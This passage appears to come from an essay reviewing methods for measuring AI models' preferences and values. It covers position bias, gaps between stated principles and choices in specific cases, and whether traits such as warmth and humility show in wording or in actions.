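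Choices also vary with how the researcher presents them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, when two professional tasks were otherwise equally attractive, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the one shown first were 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and included a position effect in the regression, which removes the average bias, but the choices of a model that nearly always picks the first option still reveal little about its preferences.

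Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found that details of a scenario could change choices too. They asked models about general principles, then gave them specific cases and calculated how far the choices departed from the stated principle:

deviation = |P(chooses by the principle in specific cases) − P(endorses the principle in general)|

The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model endorsed a principle 90% of the time, a deviation of 0.37 would mean it followed the principle in 53% of the specific cases.

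Not all of these differences are inconsistencies. One general question was whether people value looks over money in a partner. In the specific version, the model played a man named Peter choosing between two women. A model can consistently answer that most people prefer looks and that Peter doesn't. Another general question was about sacrificing one life to save five, but the specific version involved killing two to save five, which changes the moral problem as well as the wording.

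Wang and colleagues object that such choices are hypothetical because they have no consequences. The same objection applies to *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), in which models state how much they agree with a value and then select an action that expresses or rejects it. Requiring a model to perform the task it chooses is an improvement, though it is debatable how much is at stake for a model when one task is longer or duller than another.

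The objection that wording is itself conduct applies to some traits much more than others. When a person has just received a frightening diagnosis, a gentle reply is itself a warm act. A choice task might check whether the model offers to explain the next appointment, but a model could do that coldly. If warm wording and warm choices were weakly correlated, warmth might have two parts that a model can have separately.

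Humility depends less on wording. "I may be wrong" can be useful to the reader, but a model can write it without checking the weight of the sand, or check the weight without writing it. Verbosity, by contrast, consists entirely of what a model writes, so counting words already measures the conduct.
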